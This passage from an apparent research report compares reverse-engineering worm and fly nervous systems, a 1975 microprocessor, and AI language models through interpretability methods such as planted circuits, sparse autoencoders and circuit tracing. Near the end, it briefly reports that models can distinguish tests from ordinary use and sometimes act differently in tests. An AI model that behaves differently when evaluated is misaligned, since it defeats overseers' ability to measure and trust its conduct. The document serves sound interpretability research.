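They first stimulated 15 pathways whose roles biologists already knew, and wrote down the pass criteria in advance. As a control, they built a rewired network in which each neuron kept the number and signs of its connections but had different partners. Seven pathways met every criterion, including those for tasting sugar and for escaping an approaching object. Four met some of the criteria and four failed. Pathways generally worked if they supplied at least 2% of the target neuron's input. One of the four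 that met only some criteria was the connection that triggers the escape jump, where real flies also rely on gap junctions missing from the map. It worked once the researchers added a substitute for these junctions by hand.

Even seven out of 15 is somewhat generous. Two of the seven pathways control steering, and they passed because stimulating one side sent more activity to the legs on that side. In the simulated body, the extra activity turns the fly away from the stimulated side, but a real fly turns towards it.

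The researchers then placed the network in a simulated body and let 20 flies search nine arenas for 32 sources of odour.

| Simulated fly | Odour sources reached |
|---|---|
| Real wiring | 95% |
| Rewired | 18% |
| Mushroom body removed | 11% |
| Random walk at the same speed | 7% |
| Earlier leg commands replayed, senses disconnected | 2% |

Flies use the mushroom body to learn about odours. In the replay test, the simulated flies started facing a slightly different way, and those with working senses still reached 94% of the sources. The simulated fly therefore needs sensory feedback and is not just repeating a fixed route.

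The 95% is weaker evidence about the wiring than it appears to be. Minnick and colleagues wrote a rule that compares the odour on the two sides of the head and sets which way the fly turns. The network supplies one number to this rule, for how strongly to approach or avoid the odour. That number comes from the mushroom body's output neurons, which fired almost the same amount in every run with the real wiring. In a separate arena, the researchers removed the mushroom body and held the number constant, and the flies again reached every source. The wiring made the flies approach odours, while their route to the source came from the rule. The virtual fly with a worm's brain had a trained link between brain and body. This fly's link was written by hand, but such a link can also produce much of the behaviour.

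The simulated flies could also learn to avoid an odour when the researchers weakened certain synapses during training. But with the wiring as mapped, they learned to avoid the odour even if it was absent during training. About 68% of the Kenyon cells, the mushroom body's main neurons, fired whether or not there was an odour, while in real flies only 5 to 10% respond to an odour. After the researchers reduced one class of synapse to 15% of its strength, only simulated flies that had smelled the odour during training avoided it.

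### Why the fly gave answers sooner

Many of the fly's neurons are near-copies of one another. The worm's 302 neurons fall into 118 classes by the standard anatomical count, or between two and three neurons per class, while the visual model has about 700 neurons per type. Lappalainen and colleagues therefore had only one unknown number for every 62 neurons. But merging all the excitatory types into one and all the inhibitory types into another made the predictions as poor as those of a network with random numbers.

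Sparse wiring helps too. In tests on artificial networks, Lappalainen and colleagues tried to recover a network's activity from its connections and its task. The recovered activity correlated with the actual activity at 0.85 when the network had 10% of all possible connections, but at only 0.38 when it had 80%. Sparsity cannot explain why the fly was easier than the worm, though, because the worm's synapses join only 2.5% of the possible pairs of neurons.

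Fly researchers also knew more about how the neurons work. Many fly neurons fire standard spikes, which simple equations can describe, and their transmitters are a fairly good guide to whether they excite or inhibit other cells. In the map that Minnick and colleagues used, the predicted and verified transmitters implied different signs (excitatory or inhibitory) for about 4.5% of the neurons that could be checked. The signs matter a great deal. When Shiu and colleagues made glutamate excitatory in their model, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding. Spikes seem to matter less, since the neurons in Lappalainen's model do not spike.

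The questions were also narrow. Even strong stimulation of the sugar-sensing neurons activated only 455 of the 127,400 neurons in Shiu's model, so errors elsewhere had little effect on the results. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* reports that modelled activity in the fly's brain divides into small groups of neurons that barely affect one another. But it cites an earlier analysis that found similar groups in the worm, and biologists had explained the worm's touch reflex by 1985, a year before the full map appeared. Much of the apparent difference between the animals comes from comparing a few of the fly's reflexes with everything the worm does. Shiu's tests were also mostly yes-or-no questions about chosen pathways, while Randi and colleagues tried to predict the size of the response between thousands of pairs of worm neurons.

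Finally, biologists already knew much about how the fly's feeding circuit worked when the map arrived. They had identified ten types of neuron in it and bred flies in which they could switch on one type at a time. In 1986, worm researchers could kill cells with lasers but could not control neurons with light. The earlier fly research greatly sped up the predictions, so their speed does not show that a fly's brain is easier to understand than a worm's.

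### From one pathway to the whole animal

Shiu and colleagues say their model leaves out the shapes of neurons, differences between receptors, gap junctions, non-spiking cells, neuropeptides, and internal states such as hunger. They do not expect its firing rates to be accurate, and they expect it to do badly in circuits with constant inhibition or many neuropeptides. Asterisk says that the model "isn't really a simulation" because it predicts particular groups of neurons but cannot reproduce how the whole brain works. Its connections also never change, so it cannot learn.

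Comparisons with shuffled wiring also need care, because researchers often tune a model until the real wiring works, then give the same settings to the shuffled version (Liu, 2026, *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*). In Liu's model of learning in the mushroom body, the real wiring beat one kind of shuffled wiring even when each had its own best settings. It lost when Liu allowed only settings consistent with what biologists know about which Kenyon cells are active. With the mix of active cells that recordings suggest, the real wiring learned adequately in only 1 of 120 trials, each with different settings. Flies do learn, so the model must be missing something, or the recordings come from different conditions. Other results were more robust. For example, a model of the fly's internal compass needed the real wiring under every method of tuning.

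Minnick's comparison may have the same weakness. It set the strength of each synapse using a value that Shiu and colleagues had chosen so that the real wiring would respond to sugar. In the rewired flies, the mushroom body was almost silent. Stronger synapses might have made it more active and so narrowed the gap between 95% and 18%.

The maps are also uncertain. Minnick and colleagues note that their map contains about 37 outgoing links per Kenyon cell, compared with about 200 in an earlier map. *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* (2026) found that reconstructions of the compass circuit can differ as much as individual flies do, which is enough to break models trained on the circuit.

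### What the fly changes in the argument

The fly weakens the case for expecting larger networks to take more than the worm's forty years to understand. Larger networks do take more work to map and more compute to simulate, but simulating one second of activity in Shiu's model takes only about five minutes on a single processor thread. Difficulty seems to depend more on the number of separate unknowns, and on how much of the network a question involves, than on the number of neurons. A frontier model may still take decades to explain, but its size alone is not a good reason to expect that.

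Researchers have made correct and sometimes surprising predictions about fly feeding and grooming without a model of the whole animal. But nobody can predict everything a fly does, and the existing models fail on some of the same things as the worm models, such as gap junctions, neuropeptides and learning. The fly results therefore don't show that full prediction will come quickly.

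## Testing neuroscience's methods on a microprocessor

Biologists can test an explanation of a worm's or a fly's behaviour with further experiments, but they have no ground truth, meaning an independent, correct account of the nervous system to check it against. Engineers have ground truth for computer chips because people designed them. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to a chip to see whether the methods would recover what engineers already knew. The methods fell well short, even with complete data. Anyone with an AI model's weights has equally complete data, so the experiment suggests that this access may not be enough to understand the model.

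### Lazebnik's radio

The idea came from a satire, *Can a biologist fix a radio?* (Lazebnik, 2002). Lazebnik wondered why cell biologists seemed to understand less as they published more. A mathematics teacher had once advised him to test an approach on a problem with a known solution, so he imagined biologists trying to repair an old transistor radio, which has about a hundred parts.

They would buy many identical working radios, sort the parts by shape and colour, and remove them one at a time. Someone would find a wire whose loss stops the music. It leads to a long, extendable metal object, which the biologists would name the Most Important Component. A student elsewhere would then find a graphite object that seems to matter instead, and the two camps would argue until somebody discovered a switch that determines which one the radio needs. (They are presumably aerials for different wavebands.)

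These experiments might be enough to find and replace a burnt-out part. They wouldn't help if several adjustable parts were out of tune, because the fault wouldn't show in the parts' appearance or connections. The worm's wiring diagram has a similar limitation. A repairman could fix the radio, and Lazebnik thought this was because engineers share a precise language. Their diagrams give each component's key values, and engineers can recognise familiar groups of components, such as amplifiers, in a device they have never seen.

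### The chip and its three games

Jonas and Kording carried out a real version of the thought experiment on the MOS 6502, a microprocessor from 1975. It and its close variants ran the Apple II, the Commodore 64 and the Atari 2600 games console. The chip has 3,510 transistors, which are electrical switches. Jonas and Kording consider it closer to the worm than to a mouse in scale and specialisation. It should also be easier to analyse than a brain, since its transistors are all of one type and always respond to the same input in the same way.

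They worked with a simulation that tracks every transistor and wire. They used three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, in place of an animal's behaviours. The simulation runs about a thousand times slower than the real chip, too slow for anyone to play, so they simulated ten seconds of each game starting up with no one playing.

An engineer would explain the chip as a machine that repeats one cycle. It fetches an instruction from memory, and a circuit called the decoder turns the instruction into signals that switch other parts on or off. If the instruction is to add the numbers in two registers, which hold eight bits each, the arithmetic unit adds them and the chip keeps the result or writes it to memory. A clock signal times the steps.

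Each part has a similar explanation inside it. The arithmetic unit contains an adder, which consists of one-bit adders. These consist of logic gates, and each gate consists of a few transistors. The simplest one-bit adder takes two bits, a and b, and has two outputs:

- sum = 1 if exactly one of a and b is 1, otherwise 0
- carry = 1 if both are 1, otherwise 0

This account holds for every program the chip can run, and it hardly mentions individual transistors.

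### What the methods found

Jonas and Kording began by analyzing the wiring with a statistical method that sorts parts into types by their connections. They had earlier applied it to the region containing three of the chip's registers. Some of the types made sense. One contained transistors that store data from one clock tick to the next, and another contained transistors that control the registers' access to a shared set of wires. But the chip has only one physical type of transistor, and these types did not reveal what the circuit computes.

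They then disabled the transistors one at a time and checked whether each game still drew its first picture.

| Effect of disabling one transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| Every game still starts | 1,565 |
| One game fails | 186 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
| All three games fail | 1,560 |

(The counts add up to 3,511, so one of them must be slightly wrong.) The 186 transistors perform simple functions that any program might use, but someone who knew nothing about chips might conclude that some of them were Donkey Kong transistors. If a fault made the carry output of a one-bit adder always 1, a game that only adds 1 and 1 at that position would start normally, while a game that adds 1 and 0 there might crash. The fault would look specific to the second game, although the adder does the same job in both.

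In what they call a lesion study, Jonas and Kording disabled each transistor by forcing it to stay on. That is more like making a neuron fire constantly than killing it.

Neuroscientists also measure tuning curves, which show how a neuron's firing rate changes with some property of a stimulus. Jonas and Kording counted a transistor's switch from off to on as a spike, and compared each transistor's spike rate with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness. The five that Jonas and Kording present have no direct role in setting brightness, and their tuning probably arose because both brightness and their activity differ between stages of the game.

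Correlations between transistors were misleading in another way. In a sample of 64 transistors, most pairs had little or no correlation, as if the transistors worked independently, but the patterns across the whole group were very different from what independent transistors would produce. Neuroscientists have found the same combination in real neurons and often hope to learn from it how neurons interact, but the chip produces it with very simple interactions.

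An electrode placed in brain tissue picks up the combined activity of many nearby cells, called the local field potential. Jonas and Kording imitated it by averaging the switching within regions of the chip. Each region had its own rhythms, and the signal weakened at higher frequencies roughly as it does in brains. The chip's rhythms are by-products of its computation, but some neuroscientists treat this weakening in brains as a sign that a brain organises itself to stay near a critical point between two kinds of activity.

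Granger causality was also applied to the same regional signals. This method tests whether the past of signal X improves a prediction of signal Y beyond what Y's own past provides. It correctly indicated that the decoder influences the chip's status bits and that the registers influence the accumulator, the register that holds the results of arithmetic. But it wrongly indicated communication between two independent parts of the decoder, and for Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the other registers.

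Finally, Jonas and Kording used dimensionality reduction, which summarises the activity of many parts with a few shared patterns. They put the activity of all the transistors into a table and approximated it as the product of two much smaller tables with no negative entries. They then compared the six resulting patterns with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. Two patterns followed the two phases of the clock, and one followed the signal that switches the chip between reading and writing memory.

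This was the closest any method came to the engineer's account. But Jonas and Kording recognised the patterns because they had a list of the right signals, which a biologist doesn't have. They also chose to look for six patterns because that number was the easiest to interpret. Even with such a list, finding the clock signal reveals little about what the chip does between ticks.

### How enthusiasts recovered the circuit

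Others had already reverse-engineered the same chip by different means. Archaeology's *"Digital archaeologists" excavate the microprocessor* tells how Greg James, a graphics engineer, bought two of the chips for $10 each in 2009. The original hand-drawn plan had been lost. James dissolved the casing in hot sulphuric acid, then photographed the chip and stripped away its layers one by one. He traced the wires and components on screen by hand, because cleaning up the results of automatic tracing took longer. According to Visual 6502's *F.A.Q.*, written by James and his collaborators, this took him six weeks of spare time.

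The brothers Barry and Brian Silverman turned the tracing into a list of connections and spent many months writing the simulator. James, Silverman and Silverman report in *Visualizing a Classic CPU in Action* (2010) that the team made eight errors among more than 20,000 components and corrected each one during the tracing. The simulated chip soon ran real Atari games.

In the last week of December 2010, Michael Steil gave a talk that used the recovered circuit to explain how the chip works, including features that nobody had documented (Cox 2011, *The MOS 6502 and the Best Layout Guy in the World*). James had begun tracing in November 2009, so going from photographs to an explanation took a little over a year.

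All these people knew how engineers design chips. James started with an incomplete circuit diagram. The photographs did not show some hidden contacts clearly, so he drew them as they would have appeared in the factory's templates. The chip's instructions were public, and engineers could also consult a diagram of its main modules. According to NESdev Wiki's *Hanson's Block Diagram*, Donald Hanson based that diagram on work he had done from the original blueprint in 1982.

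The team also knew which details they could omit. Their simulator leaves out electrical resistance and treats switching as instantaneous. When two floating groups of wires join, it gives both groups the voltage of the larger one. The games still run because the designers intended the chip to depend only on whether each wire is on or off. Nobody knows which details of a worm's neurons a modeller can safely ignore.

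The wiring therefore contained enough information to explain the processor, at least for people who knew to look for registers and adders. The methods Jonas and Kording tested did not supply those concepts.

### What the experiment says about neuroscience

Jonas and Kording had every connection in the chip and a noise-free record of every transistor's switching, but the standard methods still did not explain the chip. They used this result to argue against the belief that neuroscience mainly lacks data. A brain is more complicated, so they see no reason to expect that more data would be enough for the same methods to explain it.

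Haspel and colleagues, including Kording, aim first to simulate the worm, which is why they can blame the slow progress on missing data even though this seems to conflict with the chip result. The wiring and the known behaviour of a transistor were enough to simulate the chip, but the simulation didn't explain how the chip worked. The same could happen with the worm, and we can already run AI models without being able to explain how they work.

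Some neuroscientists rejected the comparison, as did Gaël Varoquaux, a machine-learning specialist. He told The Economist, in *Through a glass, darkly*, that the 6502 is about as different from a brain as it could be, because it executes instructions one at a time while a brain does many things at once.

Jonas and Kording accept that brains and microprocessors differ greatly, partly because brains evolved while a small team designed the chip in a few years. But they argue that brains also have rhythms that may act as clocks, and parts that can change how they respond, so there is no obvious reason for the methods to work better on brains. For lesions, the worm's touch reflex gives one reason, because some neurons specialise in one task and killing them is therefore informative. Jonas and Kording note that losing a single neuron can markedly change a worm's behaviour, but they don't think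 that knowing where a function is located amounts to understanding it.

The choice of behaviours also made the chip look harder to understand than it is. Starting any game involves many operations, so a lesion can cause a failure in many ways. Worm biologists made progress by studying simpler behaviours, such as the worm's response to being stroked with a hair. Jonas and Kording agree that lesions would have revealed more if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation. They used whole games because neuroscientists usually can't isolate one computation in a brain.

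Jonas and Kording also left out experiments that could have revealed more about cause and effect. Apart from jamming transistors, they only observed the chip. They did not briefly switch one transistor and follow the effects, as Randi and colleagues later did with the worm's neurons, or feed chosen inputs into one small region. The simple adder above has only four possible inputs, so someone who suspected that a region was an adder could check in four trials. Jonas and Kording mention this kind of experiment as promising. Their results count against applying the standard analyses one by one to whatever a system happens to be doing, but much less against combining a wiring diagram with well-chosen interventions.

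Popular coverage stated the result more broadly than Jonas and Kording did. The blog post *Could a neuroscientist understand a computer?* (2017) notes that The Economist's cover called neuroscience's toolkit "faulty". Live Science's *'Donkey Kong' Smashes Neuroscientists in Thought Experiment* suggested that neuroscientists might lack the tools to understand even the simple logic behind the game. Jonas and Kording say that they tested the naive use of these methods, and that the wiring diagram was a crucial first step towards the simulation. They claim only that neuroscientists studying a microprocessor "would not understand it given the approaches they are currently taking", not that they could never understand it.

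### Networks with a planted circuit

Jonas and Kording recommended that scientists try their methods on artificial systems with known ground truth before trusting them on brains. Interpretability researchers now do something similar. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes making networks with known explanations, either by turning a program directly into weights or by training a network to work in a chosen way.

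Most of these tests use transformers, the kind of network behind today's large language models. A transformer alternates between attention heads, which move information between positions in a text, and MLP blocks, which process the information at each position. The tool Tracr translates a short program into a transformer that runs it. This transformer is very different from an ordinary network because most of its weights and activations are zero. A method could therefore do well on it and fail on a real model, or the reverse.

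In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) therefore trained more realistic networks to contain the same circuits. During training, they ran the network on one input but replaced the activations of one part with those it would have on a different input. The output should change exactly as it would in the original program if the part belongs to the planned circuit, and stay the same otherwise. The main networks passed both checks every time on inputs the researchers had held back from training. Training each network usually took one to eight hours on a single graphics processor.

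Gupta and colleagues used 16 of these networks to compare methods for finding circuits. A method called ACDC, which tests connections by removing them and keeps those whose removal changes the output, clearly outperformed an older method. Earlier tests had not shown which of the two was better. A faster method that scores connections without testing each one did poorly, although a refined version came close to ACDC. ACDC is much like a lesion study, but these networks are easier to study this way than the chip was, because each performs only one small task.

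Finding a circuit doesn't explain how it works, so Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) tested explanation separately in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* They gave AI agents 84 planted circuits containing 163 components, and told them which components belonged to each circuit. In one circuit, an MLP marks each x and an attention head averages the marks to compute what fraction of the letters so far are x. The agents observed each component, proposed what it does, and ran experiments to check. They then assigned its role to one of five categories, described that role in words, and said what task the circuit performs.

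| AI model | Right category | Quality of descriptions (0 to 1) | Right task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% |
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% |

More capable models now exist and would probably do better. The category scores are inflated, because always choosing the most common category would be right 44% of the time. The agents also saw example inputs and outputs, so they could sometimes have guessed the task without looking inside the network. The descriptions are the best measure of how well an agent explained the network, and an agent whose descriptions were all partly right would score 0.5. The stronger models usually proposed sensible ideas but failed to test them properly, because their plans were incomplete or their code didn't run.

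Khan and colleagues also tested the agents on a circuit that nobody had planted, one that adds three numbers in the language model Llama-3-8B. Claude explained eight of the circuit's ten components correctly. GPT-5.4 explained six correctly and three partly. The researchers could check these answers only against other people's published analysis, which the agents might have seen during training.

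If a method fails to recover a planted circuit, that is good evidence against it, provided the network resembles the ones researchers care about. Success is weaker evidence in its favor, because the circuits in Khan's test have about two components on average and ten at most, and all come from programs short enough for a person to read. A frontier model uses the same parts for many tasks, and some of its computations may not resemble anything a programmer would write.

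### Planted features and random networks

Many interpretability researchers study features instead of whole circuits. A single unit in a language model often responds to several unrelated things. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because the model represents more concepts than it has units, by giving each concept, or feature, its own direction in the space of activations. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that tries to recover these directions. It approximates the list of activations x as

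x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

where each d is a learned direction and each z shows how strongly that feature is present. Training pushes the sum close to x while keeping most of the z values at zero.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues tested four leading sparse autoencoder designs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, about 20 of them active at a time. Some features were much more common than others, as in real models. All four reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activations, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, nearly all of them common. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% and the others almost none.

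The activations had only 100 dimensions, so 3,200 directions could be combined in many ways to give nearly the same sum. The worm's modellers face a similar problem when different connection strengths fit the same recordings. TopK's success shows that the right features can be recovered even when most designs miss them. On a real model, where nobody knows the true features, a researcher could not have told from the 71% which designs had found them.

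Korznikov and colleagues then compared ordinary autoencoders with restricted ones on real language models. In some of the restricted ones, they set either the directions or the patterns that trigger each feature at random and kept them fixed. In others, the directions could move but had to stay close to their random starting points. The restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for how well another AI model could interpret their features, compared with 0.90 for ordinary ones. For editing the model's knowledge, they scored 0.73, compared with 0.72 for ordinary ones.

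Part of every handicapped autoencoder still learned, so these results are less damning than they look. Even a direction that stayed "close" could turn by up to 37 degrees. That allows a lot of learning in one of the models, whose activations have 2,304 dimensions, because two random directions in such a space are almost perpendicular. The comparison still shows that a high score is poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the model's own features.

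Applying interpretability methods to a network that has learned nothing is a stricter test. For *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained autoencoders on the Pythia language models and on copies with random weights. A language model then wrote an explanation of each feature, and the researchers scored how well the explanation identified the words that activate it. In many cases, especially with larger models, the scores were similar for trained and random networks. Even a random network gives the same word the same starting activations each time, so an autoencoder can find a feature for that word and a language model can describe it accurately. Like the transistors' tuning to brightness, the feature's response to the word is real but reveals little about how the system works.

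Other measures distinguish trained networks from random ones better. *SAEBench* (2025) reports that autoencoders from a trained Pythia model clearly beat those from a random one on most tests that use known concepts, though it warns that the comparison may be misleading because random networks themselves do badly on such tests. Heap and colleagues found that features in trained networks responded to a wider range of words in later layers, as one would expect if they represented more abstract ideas, while features in random networks stayed tied to one word or a few.

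## How reverse-engineering an artificial network differs from reverse-engineering a worm

Nobody has a correct account of either a worm's nervous system or a frontier model to check an explanation against. But many of the other obstacles to reverse-engineering them are different, which weakens the case for using the worm to predict how long reverse-engineering neural networks will take.

| Obstacle | In the worm | In an AI model |
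|---|---|---|
| Connection strengths | mostly unmeasured | stored exactly |
| Recordings | partial and noisy | complete and exact |
| Experiments | slow, and the animal changes between trials | fast and repeatable |
| Variation | every worm differs | copies are identical |
| Signals outside the wiring | neuropeptides and monoamines | none |
| Size | 302 neurons, several thousand contacts | up to trillions of weights |
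| Concepts | many neurons have a specialised role | spread over many units |
| Basic part | the neuron | no agreement |
| Behaviour | a short list of actions | almost anything expressible in text |
| Stability | the same animal for decades | a new model every few months |

### Obstacles that disappear

Researchers with access to an AI model can read its weights from a file, while modellers of the worm have to fit or guess most connection strengths. They can also save the exact value of every activation when they run the model, whereas Randi and colleagues could measure responses for only some pairs of the worm's neurons. Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, told 80,000 Hours that this access is "an enormous advantage".

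Experiments on artificial networks are also faster and easier to control. Randi's team had to wait between stimuli, and the worm's responses varied from trial to trial. Researchers can run the same sentence through a network twice, change a single activation in the second run, and know that any difference in the output comes from that change. Others can repeat the experiment on an identical copy of the model, whereas no two worms have quite the same wiring.

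An artificial network has no counterpart to neuropeptides, since one unit can affect another only through the computations the program specifies. But it does have something like the worm's changing internal states. An attention head recalculates for each input how strongly each position in the text influences the others, so the effective connections between positions differ from sentence to sentence. Researchers can see these values but often can't explain them.

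All this applies only to people who have the weights. Companies keep the weights of many leading models private, so outside researchers can study those models only through their answers.

### Obstacles that remain or grow

According to AI Frontiers, the weights of today's advanced models take up terabytes. At two bytes per weight, one terabyte holds 500 billion weights, or nearly 70 million for every contact in the worm's revised wiring diagram. Work on the fruit fly showed that size alone is a poor guide to difficulty, because modellers have far fewer unknowns to estimate if neurons of the same type behave alike. Nobody has found a comparable shortcut for the weights of a language model.

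Even tiny networks can be hard to explain. Early in 2026, researchers released networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters that they had trained on simple tasks, such as finding the second-largest number in a list. They wanted to understand each network well enough to calculate its accuracy from its weights at least as efficiently as by testing it on random examples. The largest network they thought they more or less fully understood had 32 parameters. They had put substantial effort into understanding a network with 432 parameters, not many more than the worm has neurons, but had not succeeded.

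Worm biologists also have an obvious basic part, the neuron. Many interpretability researchers study features instead of single units. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) compares features to cells, but warns that cells are well defined while its notion of a feature "remains fuzzy". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists several known problems with sparse autoencoders, including that the features they find can change with the random numbers used to start training.

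Haspel and colleagues could list in one sentence most of what a worm does. A language model accepts any text and can produce almost any text in reply, so nobody can write such a list for it. An explanation that works for one set of inputs may therefore fail on another.

The worm also stays much the same while biologists study it, whereas AI companies release new models every few months. Barez and colleagues warn of an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what researchers know about how they do it, which may widen as models grow. When Lindsey and colleagues published their study of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in March 2025, the model was already five months old. Such work remains useful if the findings carry over to later models, and at least one of theirs did.

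Finally, models can often distinguish a test from ordinary use, and Nanda says they sometimes act differently in tests. A researcher who studies a model in a test may therefore explain behavior that doesn't occur in ordinary use. Worm biologists don't have to worry that a worm can tell it is being tested, though a worm held still under a microscope may also behave unusually.

### A small network, fully explained

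Researchers' results are the most direct evidence of how much full access to a network helps. One of their most complete successes was reverse-engineering a network that does modular addition. The network adds two numbers below 113 and subtracts 113 if the total is 113 or more, so 100 + 50 gives 37.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with more than 200,000 weights on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. After about 10,000 passes through those pairs, the network also began to get nearly all the others right, an example of grokking.

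The researchers found that the network had turned addition into rotation. Imagine the numbers from 0 to 112 spaced evenly around a clock face. To add a and b, the network turns through the angle for a and then through the angle for b. It does this in three steps:

1. It converts a and b into the sines and cosines of the angles wa and wb, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number.
2. It combines these to get the sine and cosine of w(a + b). For the cosine, it uses the identity cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).
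3. For every possible answer c, it calculates cos(w(a + b − c)), which equals 1 only if c is correct.

With a single value of k, the best wrong answers would score 0.998, almost as much as the right one. The network therefore adds the scores for five values of k: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A wrong answer that scores high for one value scores lower for the others, so the right answer's total is clearly the highest.

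A sum of these cosines accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's outputs. Removing the five frequencies from the network reduced its performance to chance, while removing all the other frequencies instead improved it slightly.

This is a full explanation by the demanding standard Lillicrap and Kording proposed, because a programmer could turn the three steps into a short program that does the same job without training. The researchers could also check their account on every possible input. But they knew what task the network performed, and the task has an exact mathematical solution. Few of the things a language model does are like that. Nanda said the result inspired him to think researchers might come to understand everything important in larger models.

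### One skill in a model with 70 billion weights

Later in 2023, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, tried existing methods on DeepMind's Chinchilla, a large model for its time. They studied a narrow part of answering multiple-choice questions, which is how Chinchilla produces the correct letter once it has found the right answer. They did not study how it finds the answer. Chinchilla scored 68% on a standard set of multiple-choice questions, while a version with 7 billion weights scored 26%, about the same as guessing.

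Researchers identified 45 parts of the model, out of 5,200, that directly favour the correct letter in a multiple-choice question. Of these, 32 are attention heads and 13 are MLP blocks. They then ran the model on one question but replaced the activations of these 45 parts with those from another question. The model mostly chose the other question's correct letter, so the 45 parts carry most of the information about which letter to choose.

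The researchers looked more closely at the "correct letter" heads, which locate the letter beside the right answer and copy it to the output. They suspected that these heads find the letter by its position in the list, such as second. Three dimensions of each head's activations were enough to reproduce how it picks out the right letter, and this simplified version still worked when the researchers changed the punctuation or cut the introduction. But when they replaced A, B, C and D with random letters, the simplified version recovered only a third to a half of the performance. With the numbers 1 to 4, Chinchilla itself did badly, and the heads seemed to contribute nothing. The heads seem to depend partly on an item's position in the list and partly on the particular letters A to D.

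This partial explanation identifies where the model selects the letter and roughly how, but it does not reliably predict what happens when the questions change slightly. AI Frontiers describes the work as an intensive, months-long effort. The researchers had every weight and activation from the start, whereas worm biologists would have had to spend time collecting the equivalent data.

### Tracing single answers in a commercial model

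By 2025, researchers could trace parts of a computation much faster. Lindsey and colleagues first trained a more readable replacement for Claude 3.5 Haiku's MLP blocks. The replacement has 30 million features, but only a few are active at a time. For each prompt, they then drew a graph of which features influenced which others and removed the connections that made little difference.

In one prompt, the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to favour "Austin". A more direct route from Dallas to Austin operated at the same time. The researchers tested the graph on the original model by replacing the Texas features with features for California, and the model answered "Sacramento".

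They also gave the model the first line of a rhyming couplet, which ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active before the model wrote any of the second line. The model normally ended that line with "rabbit", but when they suppressed the "rabbit" features, it wrote a different line ending in "habit". They found signs of such planning in about half the poems they examined.

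These results explain individual answers and correctly predict the effects of some interventions. The changes in the model's answers are the best evidence. Some of the internal changes had to match the graph because the researchers held the activations in earlier layers at chosen values.

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from the method for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from those successes. Even the graphs for these examples are incomplete. The replacement model does not reproduce the original model's activations exactly, so the researchers fill the gaps with "error nodes" that nobody can interpret, and they copy the original's attention patterns without explaining them. They say that only an overwhelmingly large graph could describe the mechanisms faithfully, and that the method could easily miss a computation that matters for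 safety.

When the method works, a trained researcher can often spot the main mechanism within ten minutes and understand the overall picture in one or two hours. Anthropic similarly estimated a few hours. This is much quicker than the work on Chinchilla, but each graph covers one prompt rather than a whole skill, and the researchers have to train the replacement model first. Anthropic also noted that even on short, simple prompts, the method captures only a fraction of the computation.

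### Networks trained to be readable

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) avoided some of these problems by training networks to be easier to understand. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained transformers on Python code and set most of the weights to zero during training, keeping only the largest. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained, so each unit had only a few connections.

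For each of 20 simple tasks, a program searched for the smallest circuit that could do the task with the rest of the network held at its average activation. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks that predict code equally well.

The researchers chose three of these circuits that looked simple and worked them out by hand, spending about a day on each. One circuit, with 12 parts and nine connections, closes quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One unit detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the detector to find the opening mark and copies the mark's type to the end of the text.

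Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or, if it is nested inside another list, two. It detects opening brackets, averages the detector's value over the text so far, and compares the average with a threshold. In simplified form, two opening brackets in 40 pieces of text give the same average, 0.05, as one in 20. The researchers realised that the circuit would therefore mistake a long enough nested list for a flat one, and that stray brackets earlier in the text could make it mistake a flat list for a nested one. The model made both mistakes when they tested it. Ordinary networks of similar ability also made mistakes on long lists.

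Gao and colleagues explained a behaviour and used the explanation to predict how the model would fail on new inputs. A running copy of the model would have made the same mistakes, but nobody would have known to try those inputs. Of the results discussed here, this one best shows what an explanation adds to a perfect copy.

The method takes too much computing power to use on frontier models. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much as ordinary models of similar ability, and the team struggled to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The team has also linked a sparse model to an ordinary one, which lets it change something in the readable sparse model and produce a matching change in the ordinary one. In two early tests, this moved the ordinary model's output in the expected direction, though the effect was weaker in one.

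*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines weights one at a time and reports that many of the nonzero weights in sparse models have an understandable role of their own, while weights in ordinary models generally do not. This suggests that models are hard to understand because of how engineers train them as well as because of their size.

### Activations translated into sentences

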